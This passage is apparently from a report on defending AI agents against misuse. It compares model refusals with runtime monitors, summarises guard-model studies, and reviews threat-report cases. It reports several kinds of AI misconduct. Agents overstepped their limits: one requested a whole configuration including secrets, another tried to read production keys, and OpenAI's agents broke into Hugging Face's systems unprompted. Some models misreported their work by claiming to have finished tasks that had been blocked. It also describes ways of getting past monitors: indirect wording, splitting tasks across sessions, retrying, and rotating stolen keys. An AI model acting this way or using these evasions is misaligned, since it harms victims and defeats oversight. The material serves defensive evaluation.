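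Misuse is harder to detect when a person spreads it over more than one provider. Each company has only its own share of the requests, which may look harmless however long the company keeps them. Providers could exchange information about suspicious accounts, but comparing ordinary requests across companies would mean sharing the data of very large numbers of innocent people. That would be hard to reconcile with systems designed to stop even a provider's own staff from reading users' data.

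Providers cannot monitor models that people run on their own computers, because they never receive the requests. They also cannot monitor steps that a person carries out by hand. If the fraudster has the agent prepare his invoices and then sends them himself, the provider's record ends once the invoices are prepared. The remaining evidence of such misuse is outside the AI company, for example at a bank that receives forty payments into one new account.

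## Testing what a monitor adds to the model's own refusals

A monitor can prevent harm only on requests that the model would otherwise carry out. If the model refuses a fraud, an alarm about the same fraud stops nothing. With both defences in place, the share of harmful requests that succeed is:

share that succeeds = share the model carries out × (1 − recall on answered requests)

A monitor's recall on answered requests is its recall on only the harmful requests that the model would carry out. Published tests usually report overall recall, which also counts the harmful requests that the model refuses. Overall recall therefore overstates what a monitor adds if the monitor tends to miss the same harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

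### The same requests in three wordings

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured recall on answered requests for seven monitors. It started with 647 harmful requests from three public test sets. A language model wrote three versions of each request, an indirect one that only implies the aim, a direct one that states it plainly, and a blunt one that states it with nothing softened. Two people checked 100 of these groups of three versions. One judged that the request stayed the same across all three versions in 97% of the groups, and the other judged that it did in 100%. They often disagreed with the intended order of the direct and blunt versions, so comparisons between those two are less reliable.

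Karne sent each version to Gemma 4 eight times and counted it as answered if the model gave harmful help at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

Karne tested whether the softer wordings still drew out harmful answers, since an indirect request might just be a milder one that the model is right to answer. For the 344 requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, two automated graders compared the answers with the original request. Both graders found a harmful answer for 297 of these requests, or 86%. Human reviewers judged nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful, so most of the softer wordings got the user what the original request asked for.

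Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The table shows the results for one monitor, Qwen3Guard. The fifth column gives the success rate expected from its overall recall, and the last gives the rate calculated from its recall on answered requests.

| Wording | Model answers | Overall recall | Recall on answered requests | Predicted to succeed | Succeed |
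|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blunt | 1.9% | 99% | 75% | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| Direct | 11.0% | 89% | 69% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Indirect | 52.6% | 40% | 26% | 31.5% | 38.9% |

With indirect wording, Gemma answered 52.6% of the requests, and Qwen3Guard flagged 40% of all requests. If Qwen3Guard had also flagged 40% of the requests Gemma answered, 31.5% of all requests would have been answered without being flagged. But it flagged only 26% of the answered requests, so 38.9% of all requests got through. About two-thirds of the requests it flagged were ones Gemma refused anyway.

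These success rates apply to a user who is willing to try eight times, because an attack counted as successful if at least one of eight answers was harmful. The rate for a single attempt would be lower. The recall in the blunt row is very uncertain because it is based on only 12 answered requests.

Alarms on refused requests can still be evidence about an account, but a provider could get some of the same evidence with fewer resources by counting the model's refusals.

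### Seven monitors at one false-positive rate

Karne tested four guard models and three monitors that read Gemma's internal activity. Two of those three are activation probes. The third, Latent Guard, compares the activity with averages from known harmful and harmless requests. These are the results for indirect wording:

| Monitor | Overall recall | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Succeed |
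|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 26% | 4% | 50.4% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 67% | 21% | 41.5% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 71% | 22% | 41.0% |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 66% | 24% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 55% | 26% | 38.9% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% | 27.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 63% | 55% | 23.6% |

All three internal monitors had a higher overall recall than Qwen3Guard but let slightly more harmful requests succeed. A provider that chose between Qwen3Guard and an internal monitor on overall recall would therefore pick the one that let more of these requests succeed.

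The gap was much smaller for gpt-oss-safeguard, a large guard from OpenAI that reasons over a written policy before it decides. It caught refused requests only about 1.1 times as often as answered ones, and the ratio was 1.0 when Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B as the protected model. A capable guard can therefore avoid most of the problem when requests are worded indirectly. On direct requests, gpt-oss-safeguard had a wider gap, catching 78% of the refused ones and 39% of the answered ones.

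Loosening Qwen3Guard's threshold reduced the number of requests it missed from 245 to 85, out of the 344 that had switched from refused to answered. But its false-positive rate rose tenfold, from 1% to 10%.

The results also depended heavily on the harmless traffic used for calibration. When Karne recalibrated the monitors to flag 1% of a different set of harmless chats, Qwen3Guard missed 330 of the 344.

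Within one level of wording, the model might be answering the mild requests while the monitors flag the severe ones. To test this, Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, recall pooled over the four guards was higher on refused requests than on answered ones, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. Requests can still differ in severity within a category, but differences between categories don't explain the gap. The model answered the highest share of requests, 69%, in the category of fraud and other non-violent crime.

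### Why the model and the monitors miss the same requests

Karne suggests that both the model and the monitors treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. As the wording softened, the signal inside Gemma that separates harmful requests from harmless ones weakened, and so did a similar signal inside Qwen3Guard.

To test whether bluntness itself affects the guard's verdict, Karne measured the average change in Qwen3Guard's internal activity from the indirect to the blunt version of a request. Adding that change to the guard's activity as it processed indirect requests, without changing the text, raised the share it flagged from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect. A change calculated from indirect and blunt versions of harmless requests, which contains no information about harm, raised the share to 96%.

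This is good evidence that bluntness strongly affects Qwen3Guard's decisions. Karne ran the experiment on only one guard, so wording may matter less for the others.

### Stacking monitors

Adding a second monitor helped little once false alarms were taken into account. Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors. With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 switched requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have missed 116, only eight more than the pair.

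Karne held each pair of monitors to a combined false-positive rate of 1%. None of the pairs that raised an alarm when either monitor did was better than the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' scores worked better for one pair, which missed 133. All seven monitors together missed 184. Small differences between these results mean little, because gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts at this threshold changed between runs on about a fifth of requests.

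*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around an old chat model. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated attack against each safeguard separately and recorded which of 100 harmful tasks succeeded. They then calculated how strongly each pair's failures were correlated, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the two failed on exactly the same tasks. Fifteen of the 21 pairs failed on the same tasks more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. This doesn't necessarily mean that the safeguards work alike, since some harmful tasks may be easier to get past any defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed designed a control for this possibility.

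For the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations don't by themselves show that the safeguards overlap, because two runs of the attack against the model with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was distinguishable from that baseline. Controlling for task difficulty removed 71% of the correlation in those 15 pairs.

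When two monitors miss the same task, the provider loses just as much whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Training can reduce a shared weakness, such as a reliance on blunt wording, but if the task is hard for every monitor to recognise, the provider probably needs different evidence.

Stacking safeguards can also turn away more honest users than separate tests would suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. When the safeguards ran one at a time, 60 prompts went unanswered under at least one of them. When all seven ran together, 83 went unanswered. Some of the safeguards alter the prompt or the way the model responds, and in combination they caused refusals that none had caused alone.

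### Training a guard on matched rewordings

Karne then tried to train Qwen3Guard to ignore wording, using 450 of the harmful requests for training and the other 197 for testing. The table compares several choices of training data, with the guard recalibrated each time to flag 1% of ordinary chats. Recall is measured on the 105 test requests that Gemma answered in indirect wording, so recall before this training is 24% instead of 26%.

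| Training data | Recall on answered requests | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with harm words flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with harm words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

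Training the guard on harmful requests in all three wordings raised its recall to 98%, but its training data contained indirect wording only in harmful examples, and it began to flag one in six harmless indirect requests. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings nearly eliminated these false alarms but lowered recall to 89%. If that recall held for all the indirect requests, the share that succeeds would fall from 38.9% to about 6%.

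The remaining problem is that the guard flags harmless requests containing alarming words, such as a programmer's request to "kill" a frozen process. The original guard flagged 0.4% of such requests and the retrained one 9.4%. The last version in the table roughly halved the retrained guard's rate, but it was worse than the fourth version at catching requests that use persuasion. Many of these false alarms would probably affect security staff, who use words such as "exploit" in their work. Campbell and colleagues found that such words already trigger refusals.

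Developers often try to reduce false alarms by adding harmless training examples that closely resemble harmful ones. When Karne added 1,350 of these to the training data in the second row, recall on answered requests dropped to 4%. Many of the added examples were indirect requests on sensitive subjects, all labelled "safe", and the guard apparently learned to treat indirect wording as a sign that a request is harmless.

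The same model rewrote both the training and the test requests, so the guard may partly have learned that model's style. But the guard's average recall on 24 other sets of harmful requests also rose, from 44% to 55%, which suggests some of the improvement was general. Llama Guard 3 improved even more on the test requests, from 5% to about 90%, but its false alarms on harm words also increased more.

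### Blocking an agent's tool calls

All of Karne's requests were single chat messages in English, and the monitors judged only the request. The results are therefore a reason for caution about monitors that check what a user asks for, but they can't be used to estimate how often an agent's monitor would fail. An agent's monitor can also check tool calls, where a user's tactful wording may make no difference.

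*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested such checks on six models that were current in February, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models worked as agents in six fields, such as finance and law, with imitation tools that returned invented personal data. Most of the test users tried a jailbreak to get data they weren't allowed to have. Fixed rules checked each tool call. The researchers ran every task with the rules off, with the rules only logging, and with the rules blocking forbidden calls and removing personal data from the results.

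A run counted as a leak if the model attempted a forbidden call and personal data appeared in its answer. With neutral instructions to the model, blocking reduced the share of runs that leaked. The smallest reduction was 6 percentage points, for Claude, and the largest was 31, for GLM-4.7. The reductions ranged from 5 to 34 points with instructions that encouraged tool use, and from 2 to 13 points with safety reminders, which made the models leak less to begin with. These rules therefore helped most when the model was most likely to leak on its own, whereas Karne's monitors did worst on the requests that the model answered.

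Blocking didn't detectably reduce the number of runs in which a model attempted a forbidden call, though the test could have missed a change of less than 10 to 13 points. The test was almost certain to find no effect, because the model learned about the rules only when they denied a call, and by then the researchers had already counted the attempt. They didn't test whether a blocked user gives up or tries again.

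The experiment also can't measure how often the rules miss harmful calls, because the researchers used equivalent rules to define which calls were forbidden. A real provider's rules would miss some harmful calls that nobody had anticipated. Even in this experiment, blocking didn't stop every leak. GLM-4.7 leaked in an average of 57% of runs across the three settings. If logging alone made no difference, that implies a rate of roughly 37% with blocking on.

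Agents broke the rules in 3.8% of runs on legitimate tasks, but the rate was zero for Claude and 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. In one case, DeepSeek found the one setting it was asked to check and then requested the whole configuration, including secrets. A tool-call monitor's false-positive rate depends partly on how careful the agent is, so a provider can't assume the rate will stay the same with a different model.

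One of Claude's runs suggests another way for the two defences to fail together. In its written reasoning, Claude identified the request as a jailbreak and resolved to follow good security practice. It then left the access controls to decide whether the user had permission, and tried to read four production passwords and keys. The rules blocked the calls in that run, but they would otherwise have gone through. If a model relies on a monitor to decide while the provider relies on the model to refuse, a weakness in the monitor becomes more dangerous. There is only weak evidence that this is common, because the researchers classified such failures by keyword, but a provider can still look for it in its own agent's reasoning.

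### Monitors that make different mistakes

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compares how often different kinds of monitor miss the same harmful agent actions. The study uses 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One monitor is a set of 174 text patterns, and the others are general-purpose language models acting as judges.

Two of the language models each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their errors were unrelated, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The fixed rules missed 13.4% by themselves, but the rules and one of the models together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from unrelated errors. Combining a language model with the rules therefore worked better than combining it with another language model, even though the rules missed more on their own. Pairing language models from different companies made little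 difference.

Improving a monitor's own score didn't necessarily improve the combination either. Adding rules for cloud services cut the share of actions that the rules missed from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the added rules caught nothing that groups of three language models had missed.

The rules did well partly because they covered the kinds of action that made up most of the test. They missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a collection from cloud computing and other areas they weren't designed for. Nobody in the study tried to evade the monitors, but an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Yang found no sign that the rules and the language models made related errors, but didn't have enough data to establish that their errors were independent.

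Yang didn't test the agent's own refusals. But an agent's model is also a language model, so a monitor that isn't one, such as a rule that compares account numbers across letters, will probably add more to its refusals than another language model that judges the same text.

### Comparing the three defences

The table sets refusal training, adversarial fine-tuning and monitoring side by side, drawing mainly on the evidence in earlier sections.

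| | Refusal training | Adversarial fine-tuning | Runtime monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | The conversation and tool results in the current run | The same, after practice on jailbreaks | Whatever the provider supplies, including other conversations and accounts |
| Speed of repair | Slow, usually with a new model | Slow, and someone has to find new attacks first | As little as a day for some monitors, longer if a guard needs retraining |
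| Running cost | Almost none | Almost none, though training can be very expensive | Almost none for a probe, but up to the cost of a second model |
| Effect on legitimate users | Some refusals of permitted work | Possibly more refusals of requests that resemble attacks | Blocked or delayed work, and sometimes data retention |
| Repeated attempts | The model may comply on a later try | Success usually takes more tries | The same text usually gets the same verdict, and alarms can lead to suspension |
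| Released weights | Users may be able to train the refusals away | The same | No protection unless the user chooses to run the monitor |

A model's answers vary, so a user who sends the same request eight times gets eight chances at a harmful answer. But a monitor that reads only the request will usually give the same verdict every time, so the user has to change the wording to get past it.

### The case for relying mainly on one

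A provider could rely mainly on the model's refusals, which add almost nothing to the cost of each request and don't require anyone to store customers' data. The more misuse the model refuses, the less a monitor can prevent. Suppose users attempt misuse in 100 of every million sessions, the model carries out 5% of those attempts, and a monitor catches half of the ones it carries out. The monitor then prevents 2.5 cases per million sessions. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also raises about 1,000 false alarms, or 400 for each case it prevents. If the monitor flags 90% of all attempts, including those the model refused, a provider that counted every catch would find only 11 false alarms per catch and greatly overestimate what the monitor adds.

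That may still be worthwhile for a harm as serious as an attack on a hospital, or when an alarm causes only a brief delay. There is also good reason not to rely on refusals alone. Gemma refused 98% of the blunt requests but fewer than half of the indirect ones, and models refuse less reliably when using tools than in chat.

Relying mainly on adversarial fine-tuning makes most sense when attackers use recognisable jailbreaks, which Astra resists far better than its predecessors did. But a user could write many of Karne's indirect requests without any skill at jailbreaking. A developer could include such requests in the training, but Karne retrained only the guards, so it's unclear how well this would work on the model itself. The guards' results suggest that the developer would also need to include harmless requests in the same wording, or the model might start refusing people for being indirect.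 Neither kind of training would help with the invoice fraudster's polite notice.

The argument for relying mainly on monitoring is that a provider can repair a monitor quickly and give it evidence that the model lacks. Monitoring may also be the only option for a company that rents its agent's model and can't retrain it. But if the model never refused, the monitor would have to catch every harmful request. In Karne's test, Qwen3Guard alone would have missed 60% of the indirect requests and 11% of the direct ones. With Gemma's refusals added, 38.9% of the indirect requests and 3.4% of the direct ones succeeded. The two defences together did better than either alone at every level of wording, even though they caught some of the same requests.

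For an agent that a provider hosts itself, the strongest defence is probably a model with well-trained refusals and a monitor that checks what the model can't see or tends to overlook, such as the contents of tool calls, the order of steps in a run and patterns across accounts. A monitor that only rechecks the wording of the request adds less. A developer that releases a model's weights can't count on any of these safeguards, so it has to decide before the release whether the model's abilities are acceptable without them.

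### A test plan for a deployer

A company that deploys an office agent could test the two defences together as follows:

1. **Write matched tasks.** Collect harmful tasks that the agent could really carry out, such as invoice fraud, and write each one in blunt, direct and indirect wording. Include versions split across several conversations. For each harmful task, write a legitimate one that uses the same tools and similar language. Keep some of the tasks away from anyone who trains the model or adjusts the monitor.
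2. **Set the monitor's threshold first.** Calibrate it on the company's own harmless traffic, and check the false-positive rate separately for people whose work resembles misuse, such as security staff.
3. **Run the agent with the monitor only logging.** Use imitation tools, so that nobody gets hurt, and run each task several times. Judge whether the agent carried out the task by its tool calls and their effects, not by its final message. Logging shouldn't change the agent's behaviour, and Cartagena and Teixeira found no significant difference when they checked.
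4. **Calculate recall on answered requests.** Use only the runs in which the agent did something harmful, and count an alarm only if it came early enough to prevent the harm. If the monitor refers a case to a human, count it as caught only if someone will review it in time. The miss rate of one language model in Yang's study was 1.4% when referrals counted as catches and 9.8% when they didn't.
5. **Collect enough harmful runs.** A recall of 75% measured on 12 runs is compatible with a true recall of anywhere from 43% to 95%. About 100 separate tasks that the agent carries out would narrow this to within roughly ten percentage points. If the agent refuses nearly everything, the testers need harder tasks or better jailbreaks. Adding more tasks that the agent refuses would make the sample larger without improving the estimate.
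6. **Turn on blocking and run everything again.** The agent may react to a block in ways that the logs couldn't predict. Cartagena and Teixeira saw some models retry through other tools and others claim to have finished tasks that the rules had blocked. Count the harmful tasks that still succeed and the legitimate ones that fail, whichever defence stopped them.
7. **Let testers adapt.** Give them a fixed number of attempts per task and let them see each refusal and block, as a real user would. Record how success rises with the number of attempts, and whether the account would have been suspended before the attack worked.
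8. **Remove one part at a time.** Turn off each monitor in turn and count how many more harmful tasks succeed and how many more legitimate ones go through. If removing a monitor changes only the second number, the company is paying for false alarms. It should make sure that the monitor isn't there for a rare threat that the tests left out before it removes the monitor for good.
9. **Repeat the test when the model changes.** A new model will carry out different harmful tasks, so recall on answered requests can change even if nobody has touched the monitor. Qwen3Guard missed 71% of the requests that Gemma began to answer when the wording softened, but 62% of those that Qwen3-32B did.

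## Judging the defences by their record in deployment

Even a careful test measures the defences only against tasks and attackers that the company chose. In deployment, people misuse agents for their own reasons, may keep at it for months, and can come back after a ban. Most of what the public knows about these people comes from the companies whose models they used. To judge a defence from a company's account of a case, a reader needs to know whether the model refused, how the company discovered the misuse, how long it had gone on by then, and what the company stopped.

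### Cases from Anthropic's threat report

In September 2026, Anthropic published its cases from the previous nine months, including the hacking operation against roughly fifty organisations. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates. The group ran teams of agents in parallel, and some agents kept looking for software vulnerabilities while their owners were away. The group extracted students' personal data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

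Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity. But it doesn't say whether Claude refused any of the work, what first alerted the company, or when the operation began. The safeguards didn't prevent serious harm, and without these details a reader can't tell which of them failed.

Anthropic gives more detail on some other cases:

| Case | What Claude or a classifier refused | How Anthropic found it | Known duration | Situation when Anthropic stepped in |
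|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking of about 50 organisations | Not stated | Not stated | At least a month | The group had reached data or systems at three or more of them |
| Hacking of European political groups | Not stated | Not stated | A month | The hacker had got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Fake dating apps | Almost nothing in a sample | Not stated | At least two weeks | At least 25,000 people had chatted with fake profiles |
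| Spyware aimed at Iranians | Nine in ten openly malicious requests | Not stated | Not stated | The user had built and tested the tools |
| Guided weapons in Yemen | Many requests | Internal investigation | Not stated | The group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| Propaganda in the Central African Republic | The most aggressive request | Tip from outside investigators | Not stated | A radio station was broadcasting the material daily |
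| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Not stated | Tip from OpenAI | Not stated | The posts had reached no real audience |
| Research to enhance a virus | The whole request | The classifier's block | Not stated | The research was going on at a military institute |

No case has all four answers. Duration is missing most often, and without it nobody can work out how much harm an earlier alarm would have prevented.

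### What refusals achieved

Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests from the user who was building spyware, in line with its scores on Anthropic's own tests of malicious coding requests. But the user also split the projects into pieces that each looked like ordinary web development, and the safeguards handled those less consistently. The user ended up with a working set of surveillance tools, so the high refusal rate on direct requests was a poor measure of how well the defences worked.

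One user also got past a refusal by trying again. The user had one of several accounts that Anthropic links to Chinese police and state security. Claude first refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but on another try it gave the user guidance that named ten private citizens to target. Another account in the group got this kind of help over many sessions without any intervention.

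A refusal can still do some good when the operation continues. The user behind the propaganda in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user used claims from anonymous sources instead. The refusal may have protected the people the user wanted to name, although a simple tally would count this case as a failure because the radio station kept broadcasting.

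The dating apps are the clearest example of misuse that refusal training was unlikely to stop. The studio behind them ran more than 4,700 fake profiles and sent about 2.4 million messages through Claude in two weeks. Its instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation contained evidence that the customers were paying to talk to people who didn't exist. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some in which a customer had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Better training might have helped in those few conversations, but to catch the rest Anthropic needed to compare conversations across accounts.

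### How companies discovered the misuse

Anthropic learned of two of the cases in the table from outside tips, apparently before its own monitoring had flagged them. OpenAI had already found the Kenyan operator on its own platform and passed the information on. In another case, Anthropic noticed a network of about 70 fake news sites when they published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. That evidence was on the public web, so a monitor that reads only prompts and tool calls would not find it.

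The virus case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to alter the chikungunya virus's ability to spread and to evade immunity. Anthropic has evidence that the classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request. Because the application named a military research institute, Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The classifier's alarm therefore led to a much larger discovery, even though the request had already been stopped.

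OpenAI published its latest misuse report on 8 October 2026. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI banned accounts linked to two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, but did not disclose how many accounts. Between July 2025 and October 2026, the Iranian campaign placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen news outlets under invented names. These dates suggest that the campaign had been active for more than a year before the ban, although its operators may not have used ChatGPT throughout.

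KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors about their own work. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told the station that this helped get them caught. A more careful group could have run the same campaign and left OpenAI much less evidence. The campaign's main asset was a fake think-tank in Latin America with real employees who didn't know whom they were working for, so losing ChatGPT probably did it little harm.

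The operators' reports are also unreliable evidence of what they achieved. OpenAI couldn't corroborate all of their claims, and found that they had asked its models to look for incidents they could take credit for. But it confirmed enough to give the campaign the second-highest rating on a scale of impact, higher than any campaign it had previously disrupted.

Both campaigns used a chatbot mainly to write text, so they provide little evidence of how well OpenAI's defences stop an agent from acting. The hacking cases are more relevant to agents, and they show roughly how fast a defence has to be. One group of data thieves went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, too quickly for a next-day review to stop them.

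Stolen accounts make detection even harder. The man who attacked European political groups ran his whole campaign on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and he rotated between them so that his requests mixed with those of the real owners. The data thieves used one victim's key for about three weeks. Monitoring an account as a whole relies on the account belonging to one person or company. In these cases, the monitor would have had to separate an intruder's requests from a much larger amount of legitimate work.

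### A year of banned accounts

Case studies are chosen for their interest, but *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Four-fifths of them had misused Claude Code, so much of the misuse was agentic. About two-thirds had sought help developing malware. Only 54 had used Claude to move through a network after breaking in, but they had much higher risk scores than the rest.

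The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are doing more dangerous things with AI, but accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

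Better detection could explain the whole increase. Suppose that 600 low-risk and 600 higher-risk accounts misused Claude in each half of the year, and that Anthropic caught half of the low-risk ones both times. If it caught 25% of the higher-risk accounts in the first half and 64% in the second, their share of the sample would rise from 33% to 56% without any change in the misuse. Users also began making more requests for work inside networks they had already entered, which is some evidence against this explanation. But a detector that had become better at recognising such work would produce that pattern too.

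The sample has other limits as a record of the defences. Anthropic banned other accounts too, and the researchers included only those they knew enough about to classify. They say that automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts, but not how many each found. They also give no figures for refusals or for how long the accounts had been active. Not every account belongs to a different person. Anthropic's September report describes a man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news.

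The account holder with the highest score was the group behind GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used Claude Code to carry out much of the operation, including choosing what to examine next and adapting to what it found, while people set the direction and controlled the final theft of data. Guru and colleagues focus on how the group worked and don't report whether Claude refused, what raised the first alarm or how long the campaign lasted.

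In the analysis, GTG-1002 used 30 kinds of attack technique, no more than some low-risk users. The group stood out because its agent linked the techniques into one continuous operation. A monitor that flagged accounts by the number or type of techniques they used would therefore have ranked the most dangerous user in the sample among dozens of ordinary ones. Anthropic has responded by developing signals for long autonomous sequences of actions, which a monitor can detect only by reading whole trajectories.

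### Evidence from outside the developers

A developer can report only the misuse it has noticed, but researchers who obtain criminals' records can also find misuse it missed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, the security research group Cisco Talos recovered prompt logs from criminals' machines and concluded in August 2026 that the safeguards of several AI coding assistants "did not provide much protection".

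These logs are important evidence because Talos had no stake in making the safeguards look good, and because they cover sessions whether or not a developer had flagged them. But they are also a selected sample, since they come from criminals whose machines researchers could examine and who may have been less careful than others. People who gave up after a few refusals would have left short logs or none, which would make the safeguards look weaker than they were. The logs also predate Astra, so they can't show how its stronger safeguards perform against the same kind of user. They do establish that many criminals got useful work out of mainstream coding agents despite the safeguards of the time.

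Tests of a complete production system provide another kind of evidence, because skilled people attack all the layers at once and someone records the effort. The searches before Astra's release suggest that finding a jailbreak that works across many prohibited requests takes a lot of effort. They don't measure the effort needed for a single successful misuse, which may be far less. A fraudster, for example, can succeed with one polite request about new bank details.

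Effort is also hard to compare between tests. Tests can differ in whether testers know about the safeguards and whether they risk losing their accounts, and an hour of computing isn't equivalent to an hour of an expert's time. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which could make future results easier to compare.

### Would the safeguards have stopped a past incident?

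In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. No user had directed them to do this, so the incident was overreach rather than misuse. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards its public products had at the time would have prevented the break-in.

That may well be true, but OpenAI's announcement gives no details of those tests, such as how many runs they included or which safeguard would have intervened. ExploitGym also instructs agents to write exploits, which OpenAI's production safeguards restrict for ordinary users. The safeguards might therefore have stopped the agents from doing the test at all, without having to detect that they had gone beyond it.

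A retrospective test that replays recorded actions can show that an alarm would have sounded, but not what the agent would have done after being blocked. This limitation is more serious for misuse, because a person whose agent has been blocked can reword the request, open another account or try another company's model.

The claim also implies that the agents were running without the production safeguards, so those safeguards could not have prevented anything there, however good they were.

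To see whether newer models would behave in the same way, OpenAI built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, in which an agent could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra in none. This is encouraging evidence that Astra holds back when nobody asks it to attack those systems. OpenAI's jailbreak tests address more directly whether it would refuse a user who did ask.

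### Why no prevention rate follows

It would be useful to know what share of attempted misuse the defences prevent:

prevention rate = attempts stopped / (attempts stopped + attempts that succeeded)

Companies know about some of the misuse attempts they stopped and some of those that succeeded, but not about successes that nobody detected. Suppose a provider has records of 90 attempts that it stopped and 10 that it later discovered had succeeded. With those same records, its prevention rate would be 90% if it missed no other successes, 45% if it missed 100, and 9% if it missed 900.

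A claim of complete success can therefore be accurate but uninformative. Anthropic said it had blocked every malicious activity it identified, according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. That record excludes any activity it didn't identify. "Blocked" also covers very different outcomes. Anthropic banned one surveillance company's account during a pilot, before finding any sign that the company had gone on to target real people. It banned the hackers in the fifty-organisation case after they had stolen data. It also banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models, so the ban didn't affect it.

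Anthropic's choice of notable and new cases also biases the record, though it's unclear in which direction. These cases probably involve more skilled and persistent users than average, which would make the defences look worse than they are. But Anthropic eventually caught every case in the report, which makes the defences look better than they are.

When misuse falls, an outsider can't easily tell which safeguard caused the drop. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and with Astra it changed both the model's refusals and its monitors. If cyber misuse declined after Astra's release, the cause could be any of these changes, the limits on who can use Astra for advanced security work, or a change in what criminals were trying to do.

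In the September report, the only misuse involving Anthropic's strictest models, Fable and Mythos, was a campaign to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic credits their safeguards with greatly reducing harmful cyber work, but limited access and time may also explain the small number of cases. The Mythos models aren't open to the general public, and Fable 5 had been available for less than three months when the reporting period ended. Criminals may not have had time to adopt it, or investigators to find those who did.

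Stronger evidence of deterrence comes from a case of attempted model copying rather than agent misuse. Anthropic observed employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, trying to extract Fable's cybersecurity abilities. They gave up after the safeguards degraded their results, and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic could see why they left, which is far more informative than an absence of reports.

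### Users who move elsewhere

Zhipu's staff stopped attacking Fable but carried on elsewhere. Because misuse can move in this way, even a perfect record at one company wouldn't establish how much harm the defences prevented overall. The developer of the platform that served the virus researchers designed it to use a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. The operator returned within days of Anthropic banning the accounts. The Yemeni weapons group had already built simulation tools that didn't need Claude.

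OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already reported that the company was increasingly finding people who combined models from different developers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) warned that they might use different models at different points in the same operation. Talos's logs also include users who switched models when one refused.

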